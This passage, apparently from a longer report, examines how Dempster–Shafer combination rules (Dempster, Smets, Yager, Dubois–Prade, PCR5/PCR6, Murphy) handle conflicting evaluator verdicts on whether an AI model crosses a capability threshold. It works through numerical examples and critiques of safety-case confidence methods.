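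Evaluators 1 and 2 don't contradict each other, so K is 0. Three products go to "does not cross" and add up to 0.88: 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 and 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. The fourth, 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, stays as ignorance.

We can read evaluator 1's 0.7 as the chance that their evidence is sound. If it is sound, the model does not cross the threshold, and if it isn't, it gives no information either way. The chance that both evaluators' evidence is unsound, leaving the panel with no information, is 0.12.

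The next table combines this result with evaluator 3.

| | Evaluator 3: "crosses" (0.8) | Evaluator 3: ignorance (0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators 1 and 2: "does not cross" (0.88) | Conflict: 0.704 | "Does not cross": 0.176 |
| Evaluators 1 and 2: ignorance (0.12) | "Crosses": 0.096 | Ignorance: 0.024 |

K is 0.704, which leaves 0.296. Dividing the remaining masses by 0.296 gives about 0.595 for "does not cross", 0.324 for "crosses" and 0.081 for ignorance. The rule rescales in this way because Evaluator 3's evidence and the other evaluators' evidence cannot both be sound, so it drops the cases in which both are and keeps only those that remain possible.

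The last three numbers don't show that 70% of the mass was in conflict. A single evaluator with mixed evidence could have reported the same numbers. Ignorance fell from 0.12 to 0.081 when evaluator 3 joined, so the panel looks better informed after a flat contradiction than before it.

Reporting K beside the result fixes much of this, but K is hard to interpret alone. In the unanimous panel from the first section, all three members give a 0.42 probability of crossing. If each of them puts 0.42 on "crosses" and 0.58 on "does not cross", K is 0.73, slightly higher than on the split panel, because the rule counts one member's 0.42 as contradicting another's 0.58. If they express the same probability as 0.16 on "does not cross" and 0.84 on ignorance, K is 0. So a high K can mean that the evaluators disagree or that each of them has evidence on both sides, and a reader needs the original masses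 to tell which. K also doesn't show the number of dissenters, since two evaluators at 0.7 and 0.6 have the same effect as one at 0.88.

The result does respond to the dissenter's view, and sometimes violently:

| Evaluator 3's mass on "crosses" | K | Combined "crosses" | Combined "does not cross" | Combined ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.08 |
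| 0.9 | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.06 |
| 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Moving from 0.8 to 0.9 is enough to change which answer leads. An evaluator who leaves no mass on ignorance completely overrules the other two. The rule therefore gives the most weight to whoever sounds most certain, even though few experts could say whether they meant 0.9 or 0.99.

### Zadeh's example

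The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh raised the best-known objection to the rule in 1979 and discussed the rule again in *A Simple View of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence* (1986). His original example has two doctors diagnosing a patient, but it applies directly to capability evaluations. In the equivalent case, evaluator A puts 0.99 on "no uplift" and 0.01 on "moderate uplift". Evaluator B puts 0.99 on "severe uplift" and 0.01 on "moderate uplift".

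| | B: severe (0.99) | B: moderate (0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| A: none (0.99) | Conflict: 0.9801 | Conflict: 0.0099 |
| A: moderate (0.01) | Conflict: 0.0099 | Moderate: 0.0001 |

K is 0.9999, and the only surviving product is 0.0001. Dividing that product by 1 − 0.9999 gives 1, so the rule assigns complete certainty to moderate uplift, which each evaluator gave a 1% chance.

*An Introduction to the DSm Theory* points out that the rule returns certainty in "moderate" for any positive values in place of the two 0.01s. The result would be the same if A and B had each put 0.5 on it. If they had put nothing on it, K would be 1 and the rule would give no answer, since it would have to divide by zero.

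A developer who published this result would report moderate uplift as certain. Readers would not learn the most important fact about the panel, which is that one evaluator is nearly sure the model is severely dangerous.

### Replies to Zadeh

Shafer and other defenders of the theory reply that the result follows from the evaluators' own judgments. A put no mass on any set containing "severe", which in this theory means that severe uplift is impossible. B ruled out "none" in the same way. If both are right, "moderate" is the only answer left, however unlikely each of them thought it.

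This is correct, as a small change to those zeros shows. If each evaluator moves 0.01 of mass to the answer they had excluded, A assigns 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 to none, moderate and severe, and B assigns the reverse. The combined result is then about 0.497 for none, 0.005 for moderate and 0.497 for severe. Dubois and Prade (1985), in *Combination and Propagation of Uncertainty with Belief Functions*, had already noted that a zero and a very small value can lead to very different results under the rule. This is a problem because people leave a box empty for many reasons, and rarely because they are certain that the answer is false.

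A related reply is that nobody should treat an evaluator as perfectly reliable. Shafer's remedy is discounting, in which the analyst scales down an evaluator's masses by a chosen rate and moves the difference to ignorance. *General combination rules for qualitative and quantitative beliefs* (2009) treats this as a required first step whenever the sources aren't equally reliable. With a discount of 10%, A's verdict becomes 0.891 on none, 0.009 on moderate and 0.1 on ignorance, and B's changes in the same way. The products that survive are:

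- none: 0.891 × 0.1 = 0.0891
- severe: 0.1 × 0.891 = 0.0891
- moderate: 0.009 × 0.009 + 2 × (0.009 × 0.1) = 0.0019
- ignorance: 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01

The non-conflicting products add up to 0.190, so K is 0.810. After rescaling, none and severe each have a mass of 0.469, moderate has 0.010 and ignorance has 0.053. This is a reasonable way to represent two evaluators who flatly contradict each other.

The discount doesn't have to be large. At a rate of one in a hundred, moderate gets 0.015. Even at one in ten thousand, it gets only 0.34, with 0.33 each for the other two. So the absurd result depends on assuming perfect reliability, which no one would assume of a human expert. But somebody has to choose the rate, and no analyst can estimate an expert's reliability finely enough to distinguish zero from one in ten thousand, even though that difference changes the result from certainty to nearly a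 three-way tie.

Discounting also lowers K, the recorded conflict, even though the evaluators disagree as much as before. If the analyst discounts all three members of the example panel by 10%, K drops from 0.704 to 0.597, while the combined masses hardly change (0.577, 0.304 and 0.118).

Rolf Haenni, who works on the theory, argued in 2005 that Zadeh's example describes the situation badly. For instance, the answers may not exclude each other. A patient can have two diseases, and a model can be useless to a specialist yet very useful to a novice. If evaluator A was thinking of specialists and B of novices, they never disagreed, and the right response is to ask about each group separately. *DSmT*, which promotes a rival method, objects that Haenni solved a modified example and not the original. That objection seems weak if the modified example is closer to what the evaluators meant, but it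 has some force when the answers are exclusive, as "crosses" and "does not cross" are.

Critics have not accepted discounting as a general cure either. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* argues that two sources can be equally reliable and still conflict, and that no theory says in advance how much conflict makes the result untrustworthy. In 2012 Jean Dezert, Albena Tchamova and a colleague added a construction in which one source has no influence on the result at all, whether conflict is high or low. It works like this in evaluation terms:

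- Evaluator A puts 0.7 on "none" and 0.3 on the set {none, moderate}.
- Evaluator B puts 0.8 on "severe", 0.1 on {none, moderate} and 0.1 on ignorance.

Everything B puts on "severe" conflicts with A, so K is 0.8 and the rule discards that mass. B's other two masses are on sets that contain every answer A considers possible, so they don't change A's judgment. The combined result is therefore the same as A's judgment, 0.7 on "none" and 0.3 on {none, moderate}, and B's strong evidence of severe uplift has no effect. The result would be the same if B put only 0.2 on "severe."

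The defenders' first reply applies here too, since A again ruled out "severe" altogether. Discounting A by 10% gives "severe" a combined mass of 0.29. Still, an analyst would have little reason to look for a problem here, because the output looks ordinary and K is only 0.2. In Zadeh's example, the output is so strange that a careful analyst would look for the cause.

Researchers have also proposed different rules that put the conflicting mass somewhere else instead of deleting it, which the next section takes up.

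### Evaluators who share their evidence

Dempster's rule multiplies masses, which is valid only if the sources are independent. In the reading given above, independence means that the failure of one evaluator's evidence does not make the failure of another's more likely. Two evaluators who have never met are still dependent if they both relied on the same benchmark, because a flaw in the benchmark would mislead them both.

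Suppose evaluators 1 and 2 did rely on the same benchmark. In the extreme case, evaluator 2 adds nothing, leaving two sources, one with 0.7 on "does not cross" and one with 0.8 on "crosses". Dempster's rule then gives 0.545 for "crosses", 0.318 for "does not cross" and 0.136 for ignorance, whereas the original calculation put "does not cross" well ahead. Whether the panel leans towards safety or danger therefore depends on whether the two evaluators shared a benchmark, information that the three verdicts do not include.

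Repeated evidence makes the problem worse. If four evaluators heard the same developer briefing and each put 0.7 on "does not cross", the rule would combine their verdicts into a mass of 0.992. Adding Evaluator 3's opposing verdict would then leave "crosses" with a combined mass of only 0.03. The average of the five probabilities for "crosses" would be 0.30, because repeating a verdict can't move an average past the repeated value.

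Dependence of this kind is normal in AI evaluation. Reviewers read the same system card, use the same scaffolding and often have only the developer's account of how a test went. Safety engineers have the same problem. Ayoub, Chang, Sokolsky and Lee, who proposed a method for scoring safety arguments in 2013, acknowledged that these arguments often violate the independence assumption. Shafer recognised the issue early. He wrote a paper called "The problem of dependent evidence" in the 1980s, though it was first published in 2016, according to the periodical The Reasoner (2016).

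The practical remedy is to combine the evidence behind the verdicts instead of the verdicts themselves. An analyst can list the tests, briefings and experiences that evaluators relied on and enter each one once. This requires evaluators to report what they relied on, but surveys and grading forms rarely include a question about it.

### Scoring confidence in safety cases

Most published uses of the theory in safety cases combine evidence, or the claims that support a larger claim, rather than the opinions of a panel. An analyst assigns masses to the items at the bottom of the argument and uses formulas to propagate them up to the top claim.

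Guiochet, Hoang and Kaâniche set out one such method in *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (2015). They treat the mass on a claim as confidence and the rest as uncertainty, and they assume that the items at the bottom of a safety case "cannot be false". No mass therefore goes to the claim's opposite, and K is always zero. On the example panel, evaluators 1 and 2 could record their verdicts on "the model does not cross the threshold", but evaluator 3 could only record full uncertainty, because the method has no way to represent the belief that a claim is false.

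Later work used surveys of experts. In *Modelling Confidence in Railway Safety Case* (2018), Wang, Guiochet, Motet and Schön observed that a European railway standard recommends certain development techniques because experts believe they work, but doesn't explain how they support the safety objectives. They asked safety experts how much confidence the techniques deserve, used the answers to set the parameters of a Dempster–Shafer model, and applied it to a system that stops train wheels from sliding. The same group refined the formulas in *Safety Case Confidence Propagation Based on Dempster-Shafer theory* (2019). If a survey produces only one value for each parameter, it combines the experts' answers before the belief functions are applied, so the model doesn't represent any disagreement among them.

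It is doubtful that experts can supply such numbers. *A qualitative counterpart of belief functions with application to uncertainty propagation* calls them "often a naive encoding of qualitative expert inputs" and proposes a version of the theory that uses grades instead of numbers.

The time required is another obstacle. Diemert and Weber (2026), in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, estimated from assumed times, not measurements, that one Dempster–Shafer method would take 26 hours for a safety case of about 350 items, compared with 14 for a method that uses Bayesian networks and 13 for their own method. About 22 of the 26 hours are spent judging evidence, because the method asks for both a decision on each item and a degree of confidence in that decision, with five minutes assumed for each judgment. If an assessor could make both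 in five minutes, the total would fall to about 15 hours. Most of the extra time therefore comes from recording ignorance separately, and every member of a panel would have to spend it.

### Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples

The most thorough test of these methods is a NASA study, Graydon and Holloway's *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016). It covers twelve techniques, six of which use Dempster–Shafer theory or a close relative. Graydon and Holloway reproduced each technique's own example where they could, then altered it and checked whether the output was still believable. They found counterexamples for nine of the twelve. Two others, including the one by Guiochet, Hoang and Kaâniche, had no worked example to alter, and they thought the example for the last was unsuitable.

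Their treatment of Ayoub and colleagues' method is the most relevant because that method uses Dempster's rule. The altered safety case covers 21 hazards. For the last hazard, a fault analysis and tests together give 0.815 for "adequately controlled", 0.111 against and 0.074 for ignorance. Later operational records show the hazard occurring far more often than allowed (0.05 for, 0.90 against, 0.05 ignorance).

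Dempster's rule assigns 0.326 to the claim being true, 0.660 to it being false and 0.014 to ignorance. It makes sense that the claim now looks false. But these figures don't show the conflict, K, which is 0.74, and ignorance has fallen to a fifth of its earlier value even though the records flatly contradict the earlier analysis.

The method then averages over the 21 hazards, so the bad news barely changes the score for the top claim, that all hazards are under control. That score falls from 0.801 to 0.777. In another variant, someone entered the wrong premises into the software that proved one hazard harmless, so the proof is worthless, but the top score is still 0.765. Graydon and Holloway say an analyst might use such scores to justify not investigating. The scores stay high because of the averaging step, not Dempster's rule.

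One of their figures appears to be wrong. To show that the method is sensitive to how analysts divide up hazards, they merged the first 19 hazards into one and reported that the top score fell from 0.765 to 0.079, which would turn an acceptable case into an unacceptable one. But only three hazards remain after the merger, so the method's formula gives (0.8 + 0.05 + 0.815)/3 = 0.555. Dividing by 21, the original number of hazards, gives the published figure. A fall from 0.765 to 0.555 is still far too large for a change in how hazards are grouped, but ignorance would be only 0.075, so the method would probably have accepted the case both before and after the merger.

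In another counterexample, a formal proof supports a claim about an X-ray machine's software with 0.95 belief, and a failed test counts against it with 0.95. The technique under study used a different formula, called the consensus operator, but here both it and Dempster's rule give 0.49 for, 0.49 against and 0.03 for uncertainty. Graydon and Holloway then added a source-code inspection that found nothing wrong, with a belief of 0.6. This raised belief in the claim to 0.51 under the consensus operator and would have raised it to 0.71 under Dempster's rule. Yet the inspection may have been unable to detect whatever made the test fail, such as a wrong compiler setting. An engineer would want to know why the test failed, but neither formula requires finding out.

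Cyra and Górski's technique, also built on Dempster–Shafer theory, errs towards too little confidence rather than too much, because it multiplies belief across hazards. With 20 hazards, of which four were certainly under control, 13 very probably and three probably, it returned "very low confidence" in the system. Cyra and Górski also ran an experiment, which few others had done. They asked 31 master's students to judge short arguments, and the students' answers differed from the technique's by roughly one grade on its scale. But they had used the same answers to tune the technique, so the match is weaker evidence than it looks.

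Constructed cases can't show how often a method misleads in practice, and Graydon and Holloway don't claim that they do. They argue that the burden of proof lies with the people proposing a method, who had mostly offered a single plausible example. In *A probabilistic model of belief in safety cases*, Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina (2021) traced some of the unrealistic results to the Dempster–Shafer rules themselves, citing the 2012 work by Dezert and colleagues. They also pointed out that none of the earlier methods defines what it means for a claim to be true or for evidence to support it, so two experts' numbers may not measure the same thing.

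### Frontier AI

No well-known safety case for a frontier AI model uses Dempster's rule, although someone may have tried it in less prominent work. Barrett and colleagues instead multiplied confidences and added doubts, and wrote that they knew of no standard guidelines on which methods developers should use.

In Anthropic's survey about Claude Opus 4.6, one respondent gave no direct answer. Dempster's rule would treat that response as complete ignorance, so it would not change the combined result.

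The other fifteen put the chance that the model could soon replace a junior researcher below 50%. A cautious way to record each answer is to assign 0.5 to "cannot" and 0.5 to ignorance. If the fifteen were independent, Dempster's rule would reduce their combined ignorance to 0.5¹⁵, or about 0.00003, and raise the belief in "cannot" to 99.997%, even though all fifteen were colleagues at one company and each had said only "less likely than not".

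The original answers, before any follow-up, would have given almost the same result. Eleven respondents thought it unlikely and five disagreed. With 0.5 on "can" and 0.5 on ignorance for each of the five, Dempster's rule returns 98.5% for "cannot" and 1.5% for "can". K, at 0.97, is the only sign that nearly a third of the respondents dissented.

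## Alternatives to Dempster's rule for conflicting evidence

Most alternatives to Dempster's rule start with the same multiplication but differ in where they assign K, the mass on contradictory answers. On the example panel K is 0.704, so this choice largely determines the result. The remaining mass is 0.176 for "does not cross", 0.096 for "crosses" and 0.024 for ignorance.

In the formulas below, q(A) is the sum of the products whose sets share exactly the answers in A. Dempster's rule divides each q(A) by 1 − K.

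### Setting the conflict aside

Philippe Smets, who developed the transferable belief model around 1990, left out the division in Dempster's rule. His rule gives each set its q(A) and leaves K on the empty set, which contains no answers. Lefèvre and Elouedi (2013) explain in *How to preserve the conflict as an alarm* that this mass can mean either that the sources contradict each other or that the true answer is missing from the list. A model either crosses a threshold or doesn't, so the second meaning would apply only if the threshold were too vague for either answer to fit.

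In *On the Dempster-Shafer Framework and New Combination Rules* (1987), Ronald Yager assigned the conflicting mass K to ignorance. If Θ is the set of all answers and q is the combined mass before normalization, his rule is m(Θ) = q(Θ) + K, and m(A) = q(A) for every other nonempty set A. The panel's ignorance becomes 0.024 + 0.704 = 0.728. *Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory* (Sentz and Ferson, 2002), a survey for Sandia National Laboratories, calls this an "epistemologically honest interpretation of the evidence" because it doesn't rescale the masses. That seems only partly right, because although the rule adds no support to either answer, it counts disagreement as ignorance, and no member of the panel put more than 0.4 on ignorance.

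Didier Dubois and Henri Prade published a more selective rule in 1988. If one evaluator says "none" and another says "severe", and at least one of them is right, the answer must be one of those two. Their rule therefore moves the product of each contradictory pair to the union of the two sets. m(A) is then q(A) plus the sum of m₁(B) × m₂(C) over all contradictory pairs whose union is exactly A. When a question has only two answers, the union of a contradictory pair is the set of all answers, so the rule gives the same result as Yager's.

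Sentz and Ferson attach Dubois and Prade's names to a rule older than the 1988 one, so readers may need to check which rule an author means. The older rule takes the union of every pair of sets, whether or not they contradict each other. Evaluators 1 and 2 agree, but the older rule gives "does not cross" only 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, compared with 0.88 under the 1988 rule. When applied to the whole panel, the older rule returns complete ignorance.

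### Returning the conflict to the clashing answers

Florentin Smarandache and Jean Dezert took the opposite approach in *Proportional Conflict Redistribution Rules for Information Fusion*, which presents five rules, PCR1 to PCR5. The most elaborate, PCR5, divides each contradictory product between the answers that produced it, in proportion to the masses the evaluators put on them. For two evaluators, m(A) is q(A) plus the following sum over every set B that contradicts A:

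m₁(A)² m₂(B) / (m₁(A) + m₂(B)) + m₂(A)² m₁(B) / (m₂(A) + m₁(B))

For example, the contradictory product for evaluators 1 and 3 is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. PCR5 divides it in the ratio 7 to 8, so 0.261 goes to "does not cross" and 0.299 to "crosses".

With three or more evaluators, a combination rule must specify how to treat those who agree. PCR5 multiplies their masses before dividing the conflict. Martin and Osswald (2008), in *A new generalization of the proportional conflict redistribution rule*, objected that this penalises agreement and proposed PCR6, which adds the masses instead. For each evaluator, PCR6 gives the chosen set a share of the contradictory product equal to that evaluator's mass divided by the sum of all the evaluators' masses in the product.

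The panel shows how much this matters. The largest contradictory product is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.336:

- PCR5 divides it in the ratio 0.42 (0.7 × 0.6) to 0.8, giving 0.116 to "does not cross" and 0.220 to "crosses".
- PCR6 divides it in the ratio 1.3 (0.7 + 0.6) to 0.8, giving 0.208 to "does not cross" and 0.128 to "crosses".

As *General combination rules for qualitative and quantitative beliefs* explains, PCR5 and PCR6 differ only when a contradictory product contains the same answer more than once. This panel has one such product, which is enough to change the leading answer. PCR5 gives 0.425 to "does not cross" and 0.478 to "crosses", while PCR6 gives 0.517 to "does not cross" and 0.386 to "crosses".

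Martin and Osswald constructed a more extreme case with five experts and seven answers. Four of the experts put 0.58 on answer A, and the fifth put 0.57 on answer B. PCR5 gives A 0.19 and B 0.24, ranking B first, while PCR6 gives A 0.51 and B 0.12. PCR5 therefore seems unsuitable for combining the judgments of a panel of people.

One problem with PCR6 is that, with three evaluators, it can give ignorance a share of the redistributed conflict. For example, one of the panel's contradictory products combines evaluator 1's "does not cross", evaluator 2's ignorance and evaluator 3's "crosses", and Martin and Osswald's formula gives part of that product to ignorance. *An introduction to DSmT* (2009) states that ignorance receives none of the conflict because it contradicts nothing, but this is true for two evaluators and not for three.

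As a result, PCR6 lets an evaluator with no evidence change the panel's result. If a fourth evaluator joined who had seen no evidence and put everything on ignorance, PCR6 would raise the panel's ignorance from 0.097 to 0.310 and lower "does not cross" from 0.517 to 0.403. Dempster's rule would leave its result unchanged. Dezert, Dezert and Smarandache, in *Improvement of Proportional Conflict Redistribution Rules of Combination*, acknowledge this fault and correct it with two revised rules, PCR5+ and PCR6+, which redistribute the conflict only to the sets involved in it. Applying that principle to the example panel changes the PCR6 result to 0.550 for "does not cross", 0.426 for "crosses" and 0.024 for ignorance.

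### Averaging before combining

Catherine Murphy's method changes the input to Dempster's rule. Murphy (2000), in *Combining belief functions when evidence conflicts*, considered several proposed remedies for counterintuitive results. Her own has two steps:

1. Average the evaluators' mass functions.
2. Apply Dempster's rule to as many copies of the average as there are evaluators.

The panel's average is 0.433 for "does not cross", 0.267 for "crosses" and 0.300 for ignorance. Combining three copies of this average with Dempster's rule gives 0.669, 0.282 and 0.049. This second step is needed because averaging alone doesn't increase certainty when more people agree.

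But the same step strengthens whichever side is already ahead. "Does not cross" leads by 1.6 to 1 in the average and by 2.4 to 1 in the combined result. If the panel had thirty members in the same proportions, with ten fairly convinced that the model is dangerous, the method would give "does not cross" a mass of 0.9996. Dempster's rule without averaging would give 0.994, so averaging first doesn't protect a minority on a large panel.

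### The example panel under each rule

The last column again divides ignorance equally between the two answers. For Smets's rule, it first removes the mass on the empty set and rescales the rest, as Smets did to turn masses into probabilities for decisions.

| Rule | Where the conflict goes | Does not cross | Crosses | Ignorance | Empty set | Probability of crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
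| Dempster | Deleted | 0.595 | 0.324 | 0.081 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Smets | Empty set | 0.176 | 0.096 | 0.024 | 0.704 | 0.36 |
| Yager | Ignorance | 0.176 | 0.096 | 0.728 | 0 | 0.46 |
| Dubois and Prade | Union of the clashing answers | 0.176 | 0.096 | 0.728 | 0 | 0.46 |
| PCR5 | Back to the clashing answers | 0.425 | 0.478 | 0.097 | 0 | 0.53 |
| PCR6 | Back to the clashing answers | 0.517 | 0.386 | 0.097 | 0 | 0.43 |
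| Murphy | Deleted after averaging | 0.669 | 0.282 | 0.049 | 0 | 0.31 |

The same three verdicts give a probability of crossing between 0.31 and 0.53, depending on the combination rule. A developer that applied stronger safeguards whenever the probability exceeded 0.5 would apply them only under PCR5.

Yager's rule and Dubois and Prade's come apart once there are three possible answers. Zadeh's example shows the difference, with evaluator A at 0.99 on "none", B at 0.99 on "severe" and both at 0.01 on "moderate":

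| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Dempster | Moderate 1 |
| Smets | Moderate 0.0001, empty set 0.9999 |
| Yager | Moderate 0.0001, ignorance 0.9999 |
| Dubois and Prade | {none, severe} 0.9801, {none, moderate} 0.0099, {moderate, severe} 0.0099, moderate 0.0001 |
| PCR5 and PCR6 | None 0.4999, severe 0.4999, moderate 0.0003 |
| Murphy | None 0.4999, severe 0.4999, moderate 0.0002 |

Under Yager's rule, "moderate" has a plausibility of 1, slightly higher than either answer the evaluators favored. Under Dubois and Prade's rule, its plausibility is only 0.02, and a reader can see that the real dispute is between "none" and "severe".

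### What a reader can still see

Yager's rule fails the first test from the opening section, because a reader can't tell from its output whether a panel is split or unsure. A panel might have one evaluator who puts 0.176 on "does not cross", 0.096 on "crosses" and the rest on ignorance, and two others who put everything on ignorance. These evaluators don't contradict each other, yet Yager's rule returns the same numbers for them as for the example panel. Dubois and Prade's rule has the same weakness on any question with two answers, such as whether a model has crossed a threshold.

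Yager's rule errs on the side of caution. On the example panel, it gives crossing a plausibility of 0.82, compared with 0.41 under Dempster's rule and 0.33 under Murphy's. A developer that had to show a low plausibility of danger before release could not do so with this result, but it would still misunderstand why.

Smets's rule distinguishes the two panels because it assigns 0.704 to the empty set for the split panel and 0 for the uninformed one. This works as long as evaluators express doubt as ignorance. As the previous section showed, K can be just as high for evaluators who agree completely but divide their mass between the answers.

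Large panels make this worse. If ten evaluators all put 0.9 on "does not cross" and 0.1 on "crosses", Smets's rule leaves 0.65 on the empty set, almost as much as for the example panel. Lefèvre and Elouedi observe that with enough sources this figure approaches 1 whether or not anyone disagrees, so it stops being useful for detecting disagreement. They propose blending Smets's rule with Dempster's according to how far apart the mass functions are. The blend deletes the conflict, as Dempster's rule does, when the verdicts are identical, and keeps all of it on the empty set when they are certain and opposite.

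Like Dempster's rule, PCR6 and Murphy's method fail the first test because one evaluator with mixed evidence could report the same numbers. A result of 0.517 to 0.386 at least looks contested, but a reader might reasonably think the panelists all agreed that the evidence was evenly balanced.

None of the rules shows how many evaluators dissent. Dubois and Prade's rule comes closest to showing how far apart the evaluators are, but only on questions with three or more possible answers, where it shows which answers conflict.

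All of the rules pass the third test, since their outputs change when evaluator 3's view does. They differ in how much power they give an extremely confident dissenter. If evaluator 3 put 1 on "crosses", that would decide the result under Dempster's rule, whereas PCR6 would give "crosses" 0.53 and Murphy's method 0.36. Yager's rule would give it only 0.12, but "does not cross" would fall to 0, so the dissenter could still block the claim of safety but could not establish "crosses".

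### Costs of abandoning Dempster's rule

Unlike Dempster's rule, many alternatives give results that depend on the order in which the analyst combines the verdicts. This matters when a developer adds reviews one at a time over several weeks. If the analyst uses Yager's rule to combine evaluators 1 and 2 and then adds evaluator 3, "does not cross" gets 0.176. If the analyst adds evaluator 3 before one of the others, "does not cross" gets 0.512, because the rule turns the early conflict into ignorance and the later verdict shifts some of that ignorance to that outcome.

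According to Sentz and Ferson, Yager's own solution is to store the unconverted products, update those with each new verdict, and move the conflict to ignorance only at the end. If a developer published only the final figures, the next reviewer could not update them correctly.

The results of redistribution rules also depend on the order in which experts are combined. Martin and Osswald give an example in which one expert is certain of A and two are certain of B. If the analyst combines the two who agree first, A and B each get 0.5. If one of those two comes last, the paper reports 0.25 for A and 0.75 for B, but its formula actually gives 0.17 and 0.83, so order matters more than the paper suggests. Applying PCR6 to all three experts at once removes the order dependence and gives one third for A and two thirds for B, but it requires every original verdict and a lot of computation. With thirty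 experts who each divide their belief between two sets, the rule generates about a billion products.

Agreement among evaluators also adds little support under some of the rules. Under Yager's rule, the mass on "does not cross" can never exceed evaluator 3's ignorance of 0.2, because the rest of evaluator 3's mass conflicts with that claim. If a hundred more evaluators independently examined the model and found it safe, the figure would rise only from 0.176 to 0.2. That limit is reasonable if evaluator 3 watched the model do the dangerous task, but not if evaluator 3 misread a log.

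An ignorance of 0.728 also gives an official little basis for a decision, and Smets's rule only postpones the problem. To reach a decision, his model removes the mass on the empty set and rescales what is left, so the probability of crossing is the same 0.36 as under Dempster's rule. In Zadeh's example, the same step makes moderate uplift certain again. Martin (2019), in *Conflict management in information fusion with belief functions*, criticizes the model because the conflict visible during the combination disappears in the decision.

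In 1991, Toshiyuki Inagaki tried to avoid a fixed choice of rule by proposing a family that includes both Yager's and Dempster's. A single parameter controls how much of the conflict is assigned to ignorance. On the example panel, changing it can move the value for "does not cross" anywhere between 0.18 and 0.63. Sentz and Ferson found no well-justified procedure for setting the parameter, so an analyst could probably set it to get the answer they wanted.

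### Reporting the conflict or redistributing it

For a published safety case, Smets's unscaled masses have a practical advantage over the outputs of the other rules. A reader who has 0.176, 0.096, 0.024 and 0.704 can obtain Dempster's result by dividing the first three by 0.296, or Yager's by adding the last to ignorance. Dempster's result alone doesn't show how much mass the rule deleted. A developer could therefore use any rule for its decision and print the four unscaled masses beside the result with little extra work.

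The argument for redistribution is that readers want an answer and that ignoring the conflict discards evidence. Evaluator 3's 0.8 and evaluator 1's 0.7 are both informed opinions, and PCR6 uses them to divide the conflict between the answers, whereas Yager's rule assigns it to ignorance. Lefèvre and Elouedi reply that redistribution can also lose information. A source that disagrees with all the others may be a broken sensor, or it may be the only one with an unobstructed view of the target. A rule that spreads the conflict over the answers treats both situations alike, and an analyst who sees only the result has no reason to find out which one applies.

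The distance between each pair of mass functions is a better warning of conflict than K. Martin recommends a measure that is 0 for identical verdicts and 1 for certain and opposite ones, and that counts partly overlapping sets as closer than sets with nothing in common. On the example panel, the distances are 0.07 between evaluators 1 and 2, 0.75 between 1 and 3, and 0.71 between 2 and 3. The average distances of evaluators 1, 2 and 3 from the other members are 0.41, 0.39 and 0.73, which identifies evaluator 3 as the dissenter, something none of the combination rules does. Martin points out that the measure also gives a nonzero distance between an informed evaluator and an ignorant one, which is a flaw because they don't conflict.

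Martin proposes using the distances between evaluators to estimate reliability, so that an evaluator who is far from the others has their masses discounted before combination. With one of the settings he illustrates, the discount cuts evaluator 3's mass on "crosses" from 0.8 to 0.55, and the combined mass on "crosses" under Dempster's rule falls from 0.32 to 0.16. Martin offers this method for cases where reliability can't be measured any other way. On a panel looking for dangerous capabilities, though, it would give less weight to an expert who was the first to notice one. Martin also describes a newer rule for very large numbers of sources, which explicitly assumes that most sources are reliable and that agreement with the others is a sign of reliability.

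### How far anyone has tested the rules

The surveys contain advice on choosing a rule but little evidence that it works. Sentz and Ferson conclude that Dempster's rule may be justified when the sources are reliable and the conflict is small or irrelevant to the decision, and that Yager's rule becomes more appropriate as relevant conflict grows. If Yager's rule returns a high level of ignorance, they suggest asking whether to combine the evidence at all. By that standard, an analyst should leave the example panel's verdicts uncombined and go back to the evaluators. Martin doubts that a best rule exists and tells analysts to start from the assumptions they can defend, for example about whether the sources are independent and whether all of them are reliable.

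Both surveys rest on constructed examples and mathematical properties. Sentz and Ferson use invented numerical examples, and in one they mistakenly give half of 0.99 as 0.445 when averaging Zadeh's numbers. Martin and Osswald generated experts' opinions at random and counted how often different rules led to different decisions. This shows that the choice of rule can change the decision, but not which decision is correct, because randomly generated opinions have no true answer to compare against. Lefèvre and Elouedi also tested their blended rule on synthetic data.

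*Human experts fusion for image classification* (Martin and Osswald, 2008) combines the judgments of real experts on sonar images of the seabed. The experts labelled areas as rock, sand, silt and so on, and stated whether they were sure, moderately sure or not sure. Two experts could differ widely on the same image. The researchers needed to combine opinions because nobody knew what was on the seabed, which also meant they could not score the rules against the truth. Unlike in threshold questions, two experts who give different answers may both be right, because one small tile of an image can contain both rock and sand. *Generalized proportional conflict redistribution rule applied to Sonar imagery* (2008) applies the PCR rules to the same kind of labels and to the classification of radar targets.

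An experiment in *Application of Dempster-Shafer theory demonstrated with justification provided by legal evidence* gives some idea of how people handle conflicting evidence. Participants judged how strongly evidence supported different sets of suspects. When pieces of evidence pointed to sets with no suspect in common, most participants kept supporting both sets, roughly as PCR6 does. A noticeable minority withdrew support and became undecided, which is closer to Yager's rule. Two evaluators who read the same contradictory test results could therefore submit different mass functions without disagreeing about the evidence, and no combination rule could detect this from the numbers alone.

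The experiment measured how people judge evidence, but did not establish which way of handling conflict produces more accurate conclusions. *The application of Dempster-Shafer theory* describes most earlier research on the theory as theoretical, with little empirical work. None of these studies tests the rules on human experts' verdicts about questions with known answers, so a developer that chose PCR6 over Yager's rule, or either over a simple average, would have mathematical reasons for its choice but no evidence from such tests that it is more accurate.

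## What the mathematics of averaging probabilities shows

Averaging avoids the question of where to put conflicting mass, because each evaluator supplies one probability and the analyst combines the numbers without asking whether they contradict each other. However, the members of the example panel enter only as 0.15, 0.20 and 0.90, so information about their ignorance is lost before the combining starts.

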